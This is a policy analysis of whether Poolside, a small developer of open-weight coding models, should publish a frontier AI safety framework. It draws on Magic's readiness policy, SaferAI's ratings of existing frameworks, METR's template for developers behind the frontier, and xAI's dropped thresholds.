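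The founders haven't shared their new plans, so it is unclear whether Poolside will train anything that large. It may eventually be able to use big clusters, because a company the founders spun out in January is building a 1.2-gigawatt data centre in Texas, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia pays Poolside $6bn to license its model factory* (2026).

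## Whether a developer of Poolside's size should publish a framework

No pledge or law seems to require Poolside to publish a framework, but the argument that it should publish one anyway has three premises. First, a company that aims to build AGI is trying to build systems that could do severe harm. Second, it has to decide on its precautions before its models become dangerous, because afterwards it will be deciding in a hurry, with a launch at stake. Third, outsiders can judge those precautions only if the company publishes them.

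Poolside's founders have never hidden their goal of building AGI. Bronsdon (2025) interviewed them in *First Code, Then AGI*, a title that sums up their plan. But their plans since the Nvidia deal are unknown. If they have given up on AGI, the case for a framework rests on the models Poolside has already released and the larger one it was training in July.

### How much risk a trailing model adds

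The obvious objection to publishing a framework is that Poolside's models are too weak to matter, and Poolside can fairly say that one more open coding model changes little. Kimi K3, which anyone can also download, scored far higher than Laguna S 2.1 on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and almost matched the best closed model in Poolside's comparison, so an attacker who wanted the strongest downloadable model would choose Kimi K3. More downloadable models keep arriving. *Meituan releases the open weights of its LongCat-2.5 LLM with vision* (Franzen, 2026) describes one that can work through a codebase and revise software over many steps. Meituan, a Chinese food delivery company, gave it away under a permissive licence.

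This is a good argument about any single release, but it assumes that models that do better on a benchmark of useful work are also more valuable to an attacker. Laguna S 2.1 fits on one desktop machine, but to run the much larger Kimi K3, most people would have to rent hardware or go through a hosting company, and either could leave records. Some attackers might prefer a weaker model they can run in private. A direct comparison of the two models on cyberattack tasks would help settle this, but Poolside does not seem to have published one.

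All the developers behind the leader can make the same argument at once. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) finds that several large developers already measure risk relative to their competitors. It warns that this could lower standards across the industry, as each company cites the others to justify its own.

A model that specialises in code can still be capable in dangerous subjects. Finding a flaw in a program is nearly the same task whether the aim is to fix it or to exploit it. The link to biology is less obvious, but OpenAI wrote in its system card for GPT-5.2-Codex, a coding model, that it was treating the model as having "High capability on biology" and applying the matching safeguards. That model belongs to a general-purpose family. Laguna may have much less knowledge of biology, but outsiders can't tell without a test.

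The best reply to the objection is that a developer cannot take back open weights. Even a small chance of a bad surprise therefore justifies some testing before release.

Poolside could also write the objection into a framework by promising to publish weights only when tests show that a model gives an attacker no more help than existing open models do. That would be a weak rule, for the reason Stelling and colleagues give, but outsiders could check whether the company had followed it.

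### Magic's promise to test later

A company can reasonably wait until a model is nearly dangerous before running expensive tests, provided that it says in advance when it will start them. Magic, the other small American coding company with an AGI goal, did this in 2024. According to *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024), only four companies had published a framework by September of that year. Magic was one of them, although it had not yet signed the Seoul Commitments.

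Magic's AGI Readiness Policy calls for full dangerous-capability testing only once a Magic model scores more than 50% on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. This was a demanding threshold at the time. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers behind the frontier, reports that the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then among the strongest models, scored 48.8% on problems from spring 2024. Two years later the threshold looks very low. Microsoft AI (2026) reported 87.7% for its MAI-Thinking-1 model on a later edition of the benchmark. The scores aren't strictly comparable because the editions contain different problems, but a coding company whose best model still scored below 50% in 2026 would struggle to compete.

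An outdated trigger of this kind errs on the side of caution because it requires full testing sooner. But it protects nobody if the company passes it and carries on without doing that testing.

It is unclear whether Magic has done so. In September 2026, Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) announced base models that predict unseen text better than any openly available base model. The company's goal is "to build the best model for coding and autonomous AI R&D", and it thinks its methods are sufficient for superhuman coding agents. A finished agent built on such a model would very probably score above 50%. But Magic compared base models, which haven't been trained to carry out tasks, so it may not have reached its trigger yet. Research for this section found no LiveCodeBench score for the new models and no results of danger tests. As of December 2025, METR's index gave no sign that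 Magic had updated the policy since publishing it.

In *insert job you excel at*, an open-ended job advertisement, Magic gives its mission as building "safe AGI". It says that automated research could solve alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, more reliably than humans can alone. It's fair to ask a company with that mission for its test results, and people can use the 50% figure to decide when to start asking. Poolside has given the public nothing similar to ask about.

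Magic's update also weakens the idea that small developers can safely wait. Magic reports matching DeepSeek V4 Pro's base model with about a fiftieth of the compute, for roughly $0.5 million. It then spent about $4 million training a model with ten times the compute of the first, which beat all the open base models it was compared with. Magic estimates that the same result would have cost more than $100 million with DeepSeek's methods. The larger run used roughly 10²⁴ FLOP, about a hundredth of the threshold in California's law. A small company can therefore catch up with much richer ones on a modest budget, well before any compute threshold requires it to plan for its model's risks.

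### What outsiders learn from existing frameworks

Publishing a framework helps outsiders only if they can learn something from it, and many existing frameworks are poor. Stelling and her colleagues, most of them at the risk-management group SaferAI, have made the most detailed study of the frameworks' quality. They scored all twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A criterion might be, for example, whether the company states the largest risk it is willing to accept. Scores run from 0%, for no mention, to 100%, and firm promises score higher than phrases such as "we may consider". Two researchers scored the frameworks first, and two more checked the scores for consistency.

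Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. The median was 18%. Magic, the company most like Poolside, scored 11%, ahead of only Naver and Cohere. The table compares Magic with the median and with a hypothetical framework that combines the best provision any company has adopted on each criterion.

| Area | Magic | Median | Best provisions combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 12% | 16% | 47% |
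| Analysing and evaluating risks | 14% | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 8% | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 10% | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 11% | 18% | 54% |

The last column shows that a latecomer that copied its competitors' best provisions would have the strongest framework in the industry by a wide margin. Governance offers the most to copy, because other industries worked out long ago how to appoint a risk officer or run an internal audit. Most AI companies haven't adopted these practices yet, and seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit.

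These percentages have several limitations. The benchmark is deliberately ambitious, and it comes from earlier work that SaferAI built on. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, an Abu Dhabi company, which came third with 24%. More importantly, Stelling and colleagues scored whether a company made a promise and how firm it was, so a company could score well even if it set a threshold far too high. They also read only the frameworks, so a careful company with a thin document gets a low score. Anthropic's scores are for a version of its framework that it has since replaced.

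Pistillo (2025) reaches similar conclusions in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'*, which groups researchers' complaints under vagueness, narrow scope and the difficulty of checking compliance from outside. One of his examples is "meaningfully improved assistance", a phrase from an OpenAI threshold for weapons that reasonable observers could read differently. He suggests that companies track the simpler skills that come before a dangerous capability, using a shared list drawn up by standards bodies. This would suit a trailing developer, since its models would show the simpler skills first.

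The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that regards advanced AI as an extinction risk, argues in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* that the gaps in the leading companies' public frameworks "reflect real inadequacies in their plans". That is plausible for a company that has tried to set out its plan and left gaps. It is harder to apply to Poolside, which may have an unpublished plan or none.

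xAI's record suggests that even a weak framework from Poolside would do more than reassure people. Stelling and colleagues report that xAI published a draft with specific capability thresholds, released Grok 4, whose results on cyber tests exceeded them, and then left the thresholds out of the final version. xAI also released Grok 4 without a model card, despite a promise to share its evaluation results. The framework didn't restrain xAI much, but outsiders could see which promises the company had dropped because it had made them publicly.

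A published commitment can also let outsiders check a developer's reported successes. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of building, by 1 January 2027, an internal system at least as good at getting past its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find weaknesses. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it met the goal on 6 October. Anthropic judged its own success, so this is not independent verification, but anyone who wants to dispute the claim can refer to the original wording and deadline.

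### Ratings and criticism of smaller developers

Organisations that rate AI companies have mostly assessed better-known companies than Poolside. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, grades companies in its AI Safety Index. Its November 2025 indicators covered eight companies, not including Poolside. Stelling and colleagues included only companies with a published framework, which also excluded Poolside.

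Because the public ratings table covers only companies with a published framework, a small company that cared only about its reputation might conclude that publishing a modest framework is worse than publishing none. Magic published a short policy early and received 11% for it, near the bottom of the table, while Poolside doesn't appear there. Raters could correct this by listing companies without a framework at zero, as long as they made clear that the zero meant no framework had been published and was not a safety score.

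Ratings also differ in what they measure. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. AI Lab Watch, which judges a wider range of safety practices, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. Poolside's published trajectories would get no credit in a study of frameworks but could get some in a broader rating.

In early 2025, the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, graded the companies that had signed safety commitments at Seoul. Anthropic received the highest grade, a B-, according to *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* in Journal of Cyber Policy. Poolside had not made those commitments.

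A search for criticism of Poolside by name, on safety or on its lack of a framework, found none. One search is weak evidence, and critics may not have noticed the company. The complaints above are about other developers, several of which have published far more than Poolside. Poolside is not the only developer outside these arrangements. Stelling and colleagues note that Alibaba and DeepSeek, both much better known, had neither signed the Seoul Commitments nor published a framework.

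### What a framework would cost Poolside

A framework costs little to write but may be expensive to follow. METR's template tries to solve this for small developers by splitting the work into two stages. In the first, the developer runs inexpensive benchmarks before each release. One set measures whether the model is still well behind the frontier in general ability. Another measures early signs of danger, such as skill at finding security flaws in code or answering questions about laboratory protocols. The developer publishes the scores with each model and forecasts how much more training would take it past the threshold.

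Once a model crosses any of these thresholds, the second stage begins, and the developer must test thoroughly for dangerous capabilities. This includes fine-tuning the model to attempt harmful tasks, as someone with the weights could. The developer repeats the tests at least every six months and whenever a model uses four times the effective compute of the last one tested. Outside reviewers see the results, and the developer stops work if its security is inadequate.

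Poolside may already be too advanced for the stage at which a framework requires little work. METR's example sets the general threshold somewhat below the frontier of early 2024, and by Poolside's account Laguna S 2.1 is well past that level in long-running agent work. METR leaves the scores blank, so Poolside could choose a more recent standard, but each update would move the threshold closer to the level at which models become dangerous.

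The second stage would be a lot of work for the company that remains after the Nvidia deal. With Nvidia's investment, money shouldn't be the main difficulty, but staffing might be if most of the people with job offers leave. Under the template, a developer can sometimes argue that its model lacks a dangerous capability by comparing it with a stronger model that someone else has already tested. For biology, that could spare Poolside an expensive study with human volunteers. The argument is riskier for cyberattacks, because a model trained heavily on code may be better at them than its general scores would lead one to expect.

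Poolside would also have to adapt the template's timetable for testing. Laguna S 2.1 has 2.7 times as many active parameters as XS 2.1 and used the same pre-training data, so by the rule of thumb its pre-training took about 2.7 times as much compute. That is below the fourfold increase that triggers testing under the template, yet S 2.1 scored more than twice as high on Terminal-Bench. The template measures "effective" compute, which is meant to count better training methods as well, but a company in a hurry could easily leave those improvements out. Testing every model before releasing its weights would be simpler and safer.

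A first version of the framework could be a few pages long. Poolside could commit to running a small set of cyberattack and AI-research tests on each model, with the model's refusals disabled, and to publishing the results beside the coding scores. It would need to state which result would stop it from publishing the weights and who makes that decision. Most of the extra work would be choosing good tests and deciding which result should stop a release. This seems worth asking of any developer that publishes weights by default, whether or not it still hopes to reach AGI.
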